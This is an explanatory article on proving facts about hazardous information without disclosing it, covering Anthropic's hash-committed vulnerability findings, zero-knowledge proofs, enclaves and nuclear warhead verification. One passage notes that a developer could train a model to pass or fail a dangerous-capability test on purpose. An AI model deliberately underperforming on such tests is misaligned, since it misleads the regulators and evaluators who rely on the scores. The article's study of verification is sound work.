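# Proving facts about dangerous AI-related information without revealing it

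## The problem and the tools

Someone who holds technical information that others could misuse, such as the details of an unrepaired software flaw, may want to prove a claim about it without revealing the information itself. This problem arises in cryptography, computer security and AI governance. Methods include sealing a document and opening it months later, giving a mathematical proof that reveals only that the claim is true, and asking a trusted person to inspect the information.

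A large example dates from 7 April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model with unusual skill at computer security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker crash a program or take control of it. More than 99% of them had no patch yet, so Anthropic withheld the details. Carlini and colleagues conceded that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

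Outsiders had little evidence by which to judge Anthropic's claims. Contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports by hand, and they agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them and came within one level in 98%. The larger totals rest on the assumption that the unchecked reports resemble those 198, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* complains. Bruce Schneier and David Lie, in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, wrote that the public did not know how often the model raised false alarms. Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* recommends discounting AI companies' claims almost entirely until outsiders can verify them. flyingpenguin's *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026) objects that Anthropic published no reproduction steps, while the company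 was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near one trillion dollars.

Reproduction steps list the actions that trigger a flaw, so the sceptic is asking for the same information an attacker wants. Where a patch existed, Carlini and colleagues did publish explanations that a specialist could check. One described a 27-year-old flaw that let a remote attacker crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Before the patch, the same explanation would have shown attackers how to exploit the flaw. Waiting for patches is also slow. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of the affected software and knew of patches for 629.

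### The verification dilemma

Lawyers have met this problem in many forms. Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2022) call it a verification dilemma in *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*. A party can gain something only by letting others verify a fact, but the usual way of verifying it reveals far more than the fact. They find this dilemma when people must identify themselves to prove their age, and in business deals, government oversight and trade secret lawsuits.

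The opening example is TargetSmart, an American firm that sells voter data to Democratic campaigns. An investment firm approached it about a partnership and asked for proof of its value. TargetSmart handed over source code and client information under a nondisclosure agreement. It later alleged in court that the investors represented its chief competitor and leaked the material. The economist Kenneth Arrow had described the underlying paradox in 1962. A buyer cannot judge information without seeing it, but no longer needs to pay for it after seeing it.

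Bamberger and colleagues explain that a nondisclosure agreement is a weak remedy. It offers damages after a leak, if the victim can prove one, and it does not bind third parties. It also cannot make an honest reader forget what they have read. The remedy is even weaker for an unpatched software flaw, because a leak would harm the software's users, who were never party to the agreement.

Refusing to disclose information also causes problems. The Federal Reserve keeps the models behind its annual bank stress tests secret so that banks cannot tailor their balance sheets to them, and every year banks dispute results that they cannot reproduce. A worse case is the Forensic Statistical Tool, a program that New York City's medical examiner used to analyse mixtures of DNA from crime scenes. The office refused for years to show defence lawyers the source code. After a federal judge ordered it to do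 so in 2016, a defence expert found a function that discarded data in some circumstances without telling the user. Bamberger and colleagues do not count this as a true verification dilemma, because the office had no good reason for secrecy. Whether a company has a good reason to withhold findings it calls too dangerous to publish depends on what kind of harm the information could do.

### What makes information hazardous

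The standard account is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguishes several forms in which the information can travel, and three of them matter most here.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can work out alone; Bostrom's example is using a fission reaction to make a bomb. Showing that something is possible can be enough to prompt others to work on it. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea that is already public. An adversary must search among countless ways of doing harm, so a defender who announces which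 one worries him most shortens the search.

Concealment can also draw attention. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

These distinctions limit every technique for proving things about a secret. The techniques protect data but do much less about ideas and attention, because the verifier has to be told what is being proved, and that claim may itself be informative. For instance, Carlini and colleagues would not name a product with an unpatched flaw, but they said it was a virtual machine monitor (the software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart) written in a memory-safe language (one designed to prevent a common class of errors). That gives a determined reader fewer places to look. Schneier on Security reports that the security company Aisle replicated many of Anthropic's published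 examples with smaller public models, and knowing what to look for may have helped.

### Which secrets, and who wants proof

Software flaws are the most familiar case. A maintainer with a long queue of reports wants evidence that a new report describes a real flaw before dropping other work. Governments, investors and customers want to know whether the AI model that found the flaws is as capable as its developer claims.

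A test of dangerous capabilities might ask a model expert questions about biological weapons to measure how much it could help someone trying to build one. The answer key is hazardous because it gathers correct answers in one place. A developer that obtained it could also undermine the test by training a model to pass or fail on purpose. A regulator would want proof that a reported score is genuine, and a developer might want to check that its training data contain none of the questions, without anyone circulating the test.

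Jailbreaks are prompts or techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. Someone who finds one wants the developer to take it seriously and perhaps pay for it. Customers and regulators want to know whether the developer's fix worked. Until there is a working fix, anyone who obtains the jailbreak can use it.

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever copies them has the model and can try to strip out its safeguards. But regulators may want proof that the model a company sells is the one that outside evaluators tested. Zachary DeStefano, who worked on proofs about neural networks at Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that organisations often hire others to run their models, and these customers want to be sure that the right model processed the right inputs.

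Training methods include the recipe, the data and the amount of computing power used to make a model. A government might want to confirm that a training run stayed under a legal limit, or that it left out certain data. The developer fears that rivals will copy the recipe. If the recipe makes a model much better at something dangerous, the public has reason to fear copying too.

### Prover, verifier and adversary

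All these cases involve a prover, who holds the hazardous content and makes a claim about it, and a verifier, who must be convinced of the claim without receiving the content. They also involve an adversary, who reads whatever the other two publish, including the wording of the claim and its publication date. The prover may be lying, and the adversary may be the verifier, as TargetSmart alleged of its would-be partner.

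The statement is the exact public claim, and the witness is the secret content that makes it true. In a small example from Bamberger and colleagues, the statement is that 77 is the product of two prime numbers, and the witness is the pair 7 and 11. A public program can check the witness by testing that both numbers are prime and that their product is 77. For a software flaw, the statement might be that some input crashes version 3 of a certain program, and the witness would be that input. A verifier who receives the witness can run the check directly. The tools below are ways to verify the statement without giving the verifier the witness.

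### The tools

A **hash** is a short fingerprint of a file, easy to compute and infeasible to reverse if the file cannot be guessed. The original file is called the preimage. Two people with copies of a long contract can compare them over the telephone by hashing each copy and reading out the results, because changing a single comma gives a completely different hash. Relying on a hash means trusting that the hash function has no undiscovered weakness and that the preimage is hard to guess. The hash of a four-digit PIN does not hide the PIN, because anyone can hash all 10,000 possibilities and look for the match. To prevent this kind of guessing, the prover adds a random string, called a nonce, to the secret before hashing it.

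A **commitment** is a published value that fixes a secret now and lets others check the secret against it later. It should be hiding, so that nobody can work out the secret from the published value, and binding, so that the prover cannot later reveal a different secret. Michael Dixon of Los Alamos National Laboratory illustrates the idea with the children's books in which readers search a crowded picture for a man called Waldo. A child who has found him writes down where he is and shows the note once everyone else has finished. Dixon notes that this suits secrets that soon stop being sensitive, which is why Anthropic can use it for flaws awaiting a patch. The verifier must trust the prover to reveal the secret, and until then has no evidence that what was committed to is true.

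**Private matching** lets two parties find out which entries their lists share without revealing the rest. For example, two shops could learn which customers they have in common and nothing about each other's remaining customers. Each party has to trust that the other used its real list, because a party that fills its list with guesses can learn from the matches which guesses are on the other's list.

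A **zero-knowledge proof** convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Bamberger and colleagues explain it with a story adapted from the mathematician Ron Aharoni. A man tells a mathematician that he can see at a glance how many needles a pine tree has. She pulls off a handful, hides it in her fist and asks how many she is holding. He compares the tree before and after and gives a number, which she checks by counting the needles in her hand.

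The exchange has the three properties that define such a proof. *Completeness* means that an honest prover convinces the verifier, so the man passes if he has the gift. *Soundness* means that a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. If the handful is equally likely to be any size from 1 to 100, a bluffer passes one round with probability 1/100 and three rounds with probability 1/1,000,000. *Zero knowledge* means that the mathematician learns nothing except that the boast is true. The only number she hears is the size of her own handful, which she already knows, and she never learns the total on the tree.

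Cryptographers define that last property precisely using a simulator, which Scientific American's *How ‘effectively zero-knowledge’ proofs could transform cryptography* describes as a procedure that re-creates the steps of the proof without access to the secret. If someone without the secret could have produced the same transcript, the transcript cannot reveal the secret. The guarantee must hold for every verifier, including one who breaks the rules to try to learn more.

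The verifier still has to trust the mathematical assumptions behind the proof and the software that implements it; outsiders forged Google's 2026 proof about hidden quantum circuits within weeks. She must also know that the proof is about the same object that is in dispute, and Bamberger and colleagues stress that this link needs its own guarantee. For example, a sound proof that one version of a program has a flaw is of little use to a hospital that runs a different version.

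An **enclave** is a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. It works roughly like a coin-counting machine with a locked lid, where the customer pours in the coins and the clerk sees only the total. **Attestation** is a signed report from the hardware that identifies the code the enclave is running. The verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer, the secrecy of the signing keys and the code that examines the secret. The prover, whose secret goes into the enclave, has to trust that nobody can extract it through a defect in the chip.

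**Trusted human examiner.** In Dixon's version of the Waldo game, each child whispers the location to a parent, who announces whether it is right. A notary does similar work for signatures. An examiner can settle questions that are hard to reduce to a computation, such as how serious a flaw is in practice. The verifier must trust the examiner's honesty and competence, and the prover must trust the examiner to keep the secret. Dixon points out that a notary can be impersonated, bribed or distracted.

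Anthropic uses examiners of this kind. By 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of its models' findings and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%) as real. That partly answers Schneier and Lie's question about false alarms. But Anthropic chose the firms, and the reviewed findings are about a sixth of the 37,966 candidates. Anthropic gives priority to the ones that look most severe, so the rate among the rest could be quite different.

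## Writing a claim that can be checked

A human examiner can rely on judgement, but the other tools need a test that a computer can run. For a hash commitment, the test is a single comparison. Zero-knowledge proofs and enclaves can handle much more complex tests, but someone has to write them. In the Los Alamos National Laboratory article, Dixon says the mathematics of zero-knowledge proofs is already worked out, but that using them requires people to understand precisely what they are trying to prove.

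### A test that a machine can run

Cryptographers write such a test as a relation, R(x, w), where x is the public statement and w is the prover's secret witness. R is a public program that takes both and returns yes or no. The statement is true if R(x, w) returns yes for at least one w. Usually the prover also claims to know such a w.

For example, let x be the list 3, 8, 15, 22, 31, 40 together with the target 61, and let the claim be that some numbers on the list add up to the target. The witness is 8, 22 and 31. Checking R means confirming that these numbers are on the list and add up to 61. Anyone could find this witness by trying the 64 possible selections, so there is no point in hiding it. With several hundred very long numbers, the search can become hopeless, but the check still takes only one sum. A good relation for a hazardous secret likewise makes a witness quick to check and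 gives little help in finding one.

*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) defines a relation for a more practical case. A company wants to prove that its software always behaves as a public specification requires, for instance that it never waits forever for a connection, without revealing the software. The witness is the software and the random value used to commit to it. The statement contains the commitment and a certificate, which is a mathematical argument that the specification holds. R returns yes only if the certificate is valid for the secret software and the commitment opens to that same software. Without the second condition, the company could run the check on a harmless substitute.

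Proving such precise claims takes a lot of computation. Berrang and colleagues' general method could handle systems with up to about 4,000 states within two hours, where a state is one complete setting of the system's variables. A second method reached about two million states, but only for software in a restricted form. By comparison, four bytes of memory have more than four billion possible settings. Failure to find a certificate also doesn't prove that the company's software violates its specification.

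Bamberger and colleagues write that before any zero-knowledge proof, the hidden data must have one clear interpretation, and both sides must agree on the assertion and on what the prover will disclose about the data. Their example is a lawsuit over a stolen customer list. If the question is how many entries the two companies' lists share, a program can count them. If the lists also contain notes about each customer, an expert who hasn't seen either list must first define how similar two sets of notes must be to suggest copying, and the parties then turn that definition into a program. If some of the notes are handwritten or on voice recordings, someone must also decide what counts as the digital version.

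A proof cannot correct a bad decision made at any of these steps. The parties commit to a test early, a property Bamberger and colleagues call stickiness. This prevents later tampering but makes an honest mistake harder to fix.

### From "it exists" to "every copy is gone"

Some claims about the same secret are much harder to prove than others. As a harmless example, suppose a programmer has a secret program that makes files smaller.

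The easiest claim is that the program exists. The programmer publishes a commitment and proves that she knows a file that opens it, though this file could contain anything. The next claim is that she had the program by a certain date, which requires a commitment with a reliable date. The claim that the program works requires a relation R that tests the file's content. R could run the program on a public file and check that the result is smaller and that the original can be restored from it.

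A claim about how well a program works also needs a measure. R might run the program on 1,000 files and return yes if they shrink by 40% on average. But if the programmer knows the files in advance, she can write a program that does well on those and badly on everything else. The verifier should therefore choose the files after the programmer has committed to the program. The two also have to agree on what counts as a typical file, because a proof can't establish that.

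The last two claims are that nobody else has the program and that the programmer has deleted every copy. No test of the program's content can establish either one. Suppose she holds the only copy on Monday and a thief copies it on Tuesday. The program is identical on both days, so R(x, w) returns the same answer. R also cannot detect whether a stranger has independently written the same program.

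A zero-knowledge proof also cannot show that someone has deleted information. These proofs rely on the fact that a person who knows a secret can answer questions that others cannot. No answer can prove that a person doesn't know a secret, because someone who knows it can always act as if she did not. For example, a programmer who wipes her laptop but keeps a copy on a disk can give the same responses as one who kept nothing.

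The programmer can replace "nobody else has it" and "every copy is gone" with weaker claims about particular people, places and dates. Instead of claiming that nobody else has the file, she can prove that she had it by 1 March, report that a search of named archives found no match, and supply signed statements from everyone to whom she gave access. Instead of her claiming that every copy is gone, an observer can certify that she wiped a particular disk. She can also keep the file encrypted from the start and have a secure chip report that it has erased the only key. That report is good evidence if no readable copy ever left the chip, which is a claim about the file's history. A contract can add penalties in case a copy turns up later.

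Arms control has the same gap. Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, separate the correctness of a country's declarations from their completeness. Inspectors can test correctness by checking whether each declared warhead is real. Glaser and Goldston call completeness, or whether the country has hidden other warheads elsewhere, a very important problem but set it aside.

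### Four secrets, from a crash to a laboratory protocol

The claim that a secret input crashes a named version of a program is close to the ideal case. The statement contains the hash of the program file, the settings, and a definition of a crash. R runs the program on the secret input and reports whether it crashed. The same input normally has the same effect each time, and the run may take less than a second. A later section describes how to run this check in zero knowledge.

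A model's score on a test is harder to prove, mainly because of the amount of computation involved. R would run the model on every question and grade the answers, and a large model performs billions of multiplications for each word it writes. Dixon and DeStefano's early proof at Los Alamos covered a far smaller computation, a network that recognised handwritten numbers. The statement must also specify the exact prompts, the number of attempts and the grading method. Otherwise a developer could run the test twenty times and report the best result, or the worst if a low score on weapons questions would make the model easier to sell. Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade, but essay answers need a human or another model as judge, and the judge's errors affect the score.

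Suppose a developer claims that a secret training method cuts the necessary computing power tenfold. The text of the method does not show whether this is true, so R has to compare a model trained with the method to one trained without it. If the ordinary method takes 10,000 chip-days (one chip working for one day), the two runs together take 11,000. Proving those runs in zero knowledge would take even more computing. The parties also have to agree on the ordinary method, because almost any method looks efficient compared with a bad one. They could save money by testing small models, but then the proof would cover only small models, and some methods stop helping as models grow.

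A program may not be able to check whether a biological protocol is dangerous. For comparison, suppose a baker claims that her secret bread recipe halves the rising time. A computer can confirm that the recipe lists flour and yeast, but somebody has to bake the bread or ask an experienced baker to find out whether the dough rises that fast. Testing a dangerous protocol could create the thing the verifier fears, and asking an expert to read it would reveal it to the expert.

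Instruments can turn some physical facts into data a computer can use. Los Alamos describes a scheme for a uranium enrichment plant in which sensors cryptographically sign their readings. A program combines the readings and produces a proof that the uranium is suitable for power production, without revealing the readings to the regulator. R can check the signatures and the arithmetic, but the regulator still has to trust the sensors and whoever put the material in front of them. A proof can use an expert's opinion in the same way. If R checks an expert's signature on a report, the proof establishes that this expert called the protocol dangerous, but not that the expert was right.

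The secrets that are hardest to test are often the most hazardous, because the gravest harms happen to people's bodies and to physical infrastructure, where a realistic trial takes materials and time and may be irreversible. An event inside a computer is easier to test, because another computer can repeat it as often as necessary and then reset everything.

A second reason is that the test itself could be hazardous. R is public, so an attacker can feed it one candidate after another and keep those that pass. This matters little for software crashes, since attackers can already run the software. But a program that reliably scored biological protocols for danger would help people design dangerous ones. That is a good reason not to write such a program, which leaves human judgement. More dangerous information isn't always harder to check, though. A flaw in hospital equipment could kill people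 and may be easy to check, while the bread recipe is harmless but hard to check.

### One flaw in four wordings

Even in the easy case of a software flaw, the prover has to choose how much detail to put in the statement. Suppose a researcher has found a flaw in PaperView 3.2, an imaginary document viewer with two million lines of code. She could word her claim in at least four ways.

| Wording | What the verifier learns | What an attacker learns |
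|---|---|---|
| A flaw exists in some program. | Almost nothing. The researcher could have written a faulty program that morning. | Nothing. |
| Some input crashes PaperView 3.2. | The report concerns a real product, but the crash may be a mere nuisance. | Which product to search: two million lines of code. |
| A document can crash the image reader in PaperView 3.2. | An outsider can trigger the crash by sending a file, and the maintainers know which team should investigate. | Which part to search (40,000 lines) and what kind of file to try. |
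| An attacker can make the function `load_thumbnail` in PaperView 3.2 run outside code. | The flaw is severe, and the maintainers can probably find and repair it without further help. | Which 200 lines to search, what kind of flaw to look for, and that the search is worth the effort. |

The last wording leaves an attacker with one ten-thousandth of the code to read. The researcher has moved information from the secret witness w to the public statement x. In the first wording, the choice of program is part of w, which makes the claim worthless. By the fourth, the program, component and function are all public, and only the input is secret. R now also has to detect whether the program is running instructions from the input, which is harder than detecting a crash.

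Zero-knowledge proofs don't prevent this kind of leak, because the statement being proved is public. Berrang and colleagues point out that in the extreme case the public part completely determines the secret, so anyone who can verify the proof could in principle reconstruct the secret. They leave it to the user to choose a safe specification and say that finding a systematic way to do this is an open problem.

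A claim can also narrow down the program without naming it. The researcher could publish a list of 500 widely used programs and prove that she can crash one of them, without revealing which. That might be enough for a government that wants to know whether an AI model can find flaws in real software. It would be of little use to the maintainers of PaperView, who would see only a 1 in 500 chance that the problem was theirs. Anthropic's remark about an unnamed virtual machine monitor is another claim of this kind.

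The second wording is usually a sensible limit for a public claim. It rules out the trick with the home-made program, and an attacker would still have to do most of the work. The researcher can send the details privately to the maintainers, who need them anyway. A later section covers who should receive which version and when even the second wording reveals too much.

### Comparing a secret with a trusted reference

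Sometimes writing R requires describing the secret. For example, a program that recognised nuclear warheads would have to contain a description of one. The prover may instead be able to show that one hidden object matches another that the verifier already trusts.

Researchers have developed this idea furthest for arms control. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) recounts that American and Russian treaties verified the dismantling of missiles and bombers rather than of the warheads themselves, partly because inspecting a warhead could reveal its design. A treaty that required countries to dismantle warheads would need some way to tell a real one from a dummy.

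An older approach to verifying nuclear warheads measures a few agreed properties, such as the presence of plutonium and a minimum mass. An electronic device called an information barrier hides the measurements and displays only a pass or a fail. In their 2012 conference paper *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston note that once the parties fix the thresholds, the host country knows exactly which substitutions will pass. Each side also has to trust a complicated device that the other side may have tampered with.

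Their alternative is to compare each warhead with one that inspectors accept as genuine. "You just need to know that one warhead is good," Alexander Glaser said in Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013). In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston worked out a design in which nobody measures the sensitive information, so there is nothing to hide afterwards.

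They introduce the idea with marbles. Alice has two small bags and wants to convince Bob that both hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that they match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob counts again. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number of marbles. Bob never learns how many marbles were in those two buckets beforehand, so the totals tell him almost nothing about how many were in the bags. If Alice had prepared one mismatched pair, Bob would have had a nine in ten chance of catching it.

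The warhead test uses bubbles instead of marbles. Its detectors are tubes of a special emulsion in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, and they have no electronics for either side to tamper with. A machine fires neutrons through the warhead, and fewer reach the detectors behind dense material. The pattern across all the detectors is therefore a kind of X-ray picture, which would reveal the warhead's design.

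Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, describe how to avoid showing that picture:

1. The two sides agree on a number, N_max, which is how many bubbles each detector would collect with nothing in the way.
2. The host, in private, preloads every detector with enough bubbles to make up the difference between N_max and the count that it expects from a genuine warhead.
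3. The inspector decides at random which set of preloaded detectors goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the warhead under inspection.
4. Both objects receive the same dose of neutrons, and the two sides count the bubbles.

Suppose N_max is 1,200. If a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 700 bubbles in one detector and 400 in another, the host preloads those detectors with 500 and 800 bubbles. The host does the same for the other detectors, so the inspector sees about 1,200 bubbles in each one, a number she knew before she arrived. If a fake warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 800 bubbles in the first detector instead of 700, that detector shows about 1,300.

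The random variation in the totals must not reveal anything either. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average, so a count of 1,200 typically varies by about 35. If the host could preload exactly 500 bubbles every time, only the other 700 would vary, and over many tests an inspector could work out the number 700 from the smaller spread. The host therefore uses neutrons to make the preload too, which gives it its own Poisson noise. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, so the total has an average and variance of 1,200 however it is divided. The inspector could have generated the same numbers without running the test, which is a physical version of the simulator argument from cryptography.

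The random choice in step 3 guards against an obvious fraud, in which a host with a fake warhead preloads one set of detectors to match the fake. With one reference and one fake, that set has an even chance of ending up behind the reference, where it would give the wrong total. The host's chance of passing five rounds this way is 1 in 32. Philippe and colleagues also consider ten objects, of which only the reference is genuine. If a mismatched measurement has a 10% chance of passing, the host escapes detection with probability 0.19. They suggest that this risk of being caught may be enough to deter cheating, and inspectors can lower the host's chance of escape by repeating the test.

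### What the experiments found

Philippe and colleagues tested the method on 2-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a metal hood, with seven detectors behind them. They added up ten exposures to reach an N_max of 1,191. When the hidden pattern matched the reference, the counts were flat within the expected noise. They then tried four fakes. Swapping the pattern from left to right, adding a steel cube and removing a steel cube all produced clear differences. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect, because a genuine object would produce a deviation that large about 13 times in 1,000. They recommend a stricter criterion or repeated tests for such small changes. The experiment used only one viewing angle and one neutron energy.

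Cubes of different metals are easier to tell apart than two forms of uranium. In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017) argue that the original Princeton method can miss a well-chosen substitute material. Their method uses high-energy photons, which each isotope absorbs at characteristic energies. A foil whose composition only the host knows is placed behind the object, and the inspector sees the combined signal of object and foil. The team used depleted uranium in place of a warhead and lead as the fake, matching the mass per unit area to within 1%. The fakes differed from the reference by 7.9 to 10.7 standard deviations, or 4.6 when lead replaced only half the uranium. A genuine object differed by 1.7, below the alarm level of 3.

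This gain in sensitivity makes the method somewhat less secret. Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that it is not zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees a detailed spectrum and might combine several of its peaks to work out what the foil should hide. They propose adding plates of secret thickness so that she could calculate only an upper limit. Their test objects were much thinner than real warheads. They estimate that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million would need 15 minutes to 5 hours for each view of a realistic warhead.

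Kowitt and colleagues reduced what the inspector sees to a few numbers. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons strongly at certain energies, and a neutron's energy can be calculated from its flight time. Their device counts neutrons in two time windows, one where uranium-235 absorbs them and one where it does not, and the inspector compares the counts. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 ± 0.008 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 ± 0.016 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations. These figures come from the two days when the neutron source was stable, and the team has not yet tested fakes that contain the right material in the wrong shape.

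The circuit has about 500 ordinary components, each large enough to X-ray individually, and only 15 of them handle the raw signal. To guard against tampering, the inspectors could supply ten copies of the device and the host could take eight of them apart. If two of the ten were rigged, the chance that neither would be taken apart is 1 in 45.

### Who vouches for the reference?

All these methods show that two objects match. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a Sandia National Laboratories review of the Princeton proposal, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out that every object the host presents could match and still be equivalent to an empty container. Inspectors therefore need an independent reason to believe that the reference is a warhead. One proposal is to pick a missile at random during an unannounced visit and take its warhead, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with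 dummies. Someone must guard that warhead for as long as inspections continue, because the Princeton method needs it at every test. Vavrek and colleagues say that how to authenticate the reference is an open question, and that answering it requires classified knowledge. Kowitt and colleagues leave it to treaty negotiators.

Marleau and colleagues also warn that a test that goes wrong can leak the secret. If the neutron source failed to switch on in the example above, the inspector would count 500 and 800 bubbles, subtract them from 1,200 and learn part of the secret. A slight misalignment would reveal the edges of internal parts. Glaser and Goldston suggest letting the host look at the detectors before the inspector does. To stop the host from altering them, a camera would photograph the detectors before the host saw them, and the film would stay undeveloped until the host approved the release.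 The photographs would act as a commitment. None of this has been used in a real treaty inspection, and according to Kowitt and colleagues, no state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another.

A verifier can more easily authenticate a reference she has handled herself. An evaluator who tests an AI model can record a hash of its weights during the test and use it later to check whether the company is selling the same weights. Neither side has to write a program that defines a safe model, but the comparison is only as informative as the original evaluation. A new biological protocol may have no suitable reference, and keeping a known dangerous protocol for comparison would create another secret to guard.

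## Sealing a finding with a hash and opening it later

A prover who only wants to show that she had a certain file by a certain date needs a hash and someone else's clock. The procedure has five steps:

1. She writes the finding in a fixed format. The resulting text is m.
2. She generates a nonce r, a random string of perhaps 32 bytes, and stores it with m.
3. She computes the commitment c = H(m, r), where H is a public hash function, and publishes c.
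4. Someone independent records c and the date.
5. When the secret is safe to publish, she reveals m and r. Anyone can then compute H(m, r) and check that it equals c.

The format has to be fixed because even one extra space in the report would change the hash. It must also show where m ends and r begins. If she just writes one after the other, "line 12" followed by the nonce 5083 is identical to "line 125" followed by the nonce 083, so she could open the same commitment in two ways. Giving every nonce the same length prevents this.

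She also has to keep r until the opening. If she loses it, she can't open the commitment even if she still has the report.

### Hiding and binding

Cryptographers define hiding with a game. An adversary picks two messages, m₀ and m₁. The prover tosses a coin to choose b = 0 or b = 1, generates a random r and hands over c = H(m_b, r). The adversary then guesses b. The commitment is hiding if every adversary with a realistic amount of computing power has

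Pr[the guess is right] ≤ 1/2 + ε,

where ε is negligibly small. The adversary already knows both messages and has to work out only which one the prover chose, so a commitment that passes this test can protect even a secret as short as "yes" or "no".

Binding means that nobody with realistic computing power can find two different messages m and m′, with nonces r and r′, such that H(m, r) = H(m′, r′).

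No commitment can be both hiding and binding against unlimited computing power. If the commitment c can be opened to only one message, an adversary who can try every possibility will find that message. If c can be opened to several messages, a prover with the same power can find another way to open it.

Carlini and colleagues, who used hashes in this way for the flaws that Mythos Preview found, credit both properties to preimage resistance, meaning that nobody can work backwards from a hash to the file. This is a slight simplification, because binding depends on collision resistance, meaning that nobody can find two different files with the same hash. They used SHA-3-224, which produces 224-bit hashes, and the best general method of finding a collision would take about 2¹¹² attempts. At a trillion attempts a second, that is roughly 160 trillion years, so their commitments are binding in practice.

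Preimage resistance isn't enough for hiding either, as the example of the four-digit PIN showed.

### Guessing what is inside

Suppose a researcher seals a finding about PaperView 3.2, the imaginary document viewer, as one short line that gives the program, function, kind of flaw and severity, with no nonce. An attacker who knows this format can list 200 million possible lines by combining 500 popular programs, 5,000 functions in each, 20 kinds of flaw and 4 levels of severity. A laptop that computes a million hashes a second can check them all in 200 seconds. The attacker then learns which function to study from the line whose hash equals c.

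A nonce of only 16 bytes stops this. It has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and the attacker would have to try each one with each line. At a trillion hashes a second, that would take about 10¹⁹ years for a single line.

A hash without a nonce leaks information in two other ways. Someone who has an apparently leaked report can hash it to check whether it is genuine. If two companies seal the same short text, their hashes are identical, so everyone can see that they agree. A nonce prevents both. Where a verifier must be able to hash her own guesses, as with sealed test answers, a deliberately slow hash can make each guess take longer.

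### Dating a commitment

A hash on the prover's own website is weak evidence of a date because she can edit the page, so she needs a record she can't alter. A timestamping service signs the hash together with the current time and sends back the signed note. The service sees only c, so it learns nothing about the secret, but verifiers have to trust its clock and its signing key. A newspaper advertisement requires less trust because thousands of people hold copies. Web archives, public mailing lists and blockchains can also date a hash, and a careful prover uses more than one of these methods.

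A record of this kind shows that the file existed by that date. If a verifier also wants to know that the file isn't older than the prover claims, the prover can include something in it that nobody could have known earlier, such as that morning's lottery numbers. This shows that she finished the file after the draw, though the finding it describes could still be older.

### Fifteen hashes and a public ledger

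Carlini and colleagues published 15 hashes with their April 2026 post about Mythos Preview. Seven are of written reports, and eight are of proofs of concept, which are files that demonstrate a flaw by triggering it. Short labels, such as "Lock screen bypass on smart phone", indicate roughly what each file concerns. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the document once it had finished the disclosure process, at most 135 days after reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. The post doesn't give the dates on which Anthropic reported the flaws, so outsiders can't work out the deadlines from it.

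One hash belongs to the flaw in the unnamed virtual machine monitor. In November, Anthropic's list of published flaws included one in Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor written in the memory-safe language Rust. The Firecracker flaw fits the April description, but that doesn't prove it is the same flaw. To prove that, Anthropic would have to publish the April file so that others could hash it and compare. The hash in the ledger entry for the Firecracker flaw can't be used for this comparison, because Anthropic made it from a different document and with a different version of SHA-3.

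The ledger opened on 22 May 2026 and covers flaws that Anthropic's models found in open-source software. The next day Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, wrote on a public security mailing list that the ledger had 1,611 entries. He also noted that Anthropic used "disclosed" to mean reported to maintainers, not made public. By 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries, and Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings across 680 projects.

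The ledger does not cover the far larger number of vulnerabilities found by partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that they found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, based on a survey of some partners.

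Each entry in the ledger is a SHA-3-512 hash of one finding. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes the preimage, which is a text in JSON, a common format for structured data, with the fields in alphabetical order and no spaces between them. It contains:

- the finding's identifier, title, creation time and discovery time
- the project, the exact version of its code, the location of the flaw and the kind of flaw
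- the severity according to Claude (Anthropic's name for its models) and according to an outside security firm
- a description, technical details and steps to reproduce the flaw
- a hash of the proof of concept.

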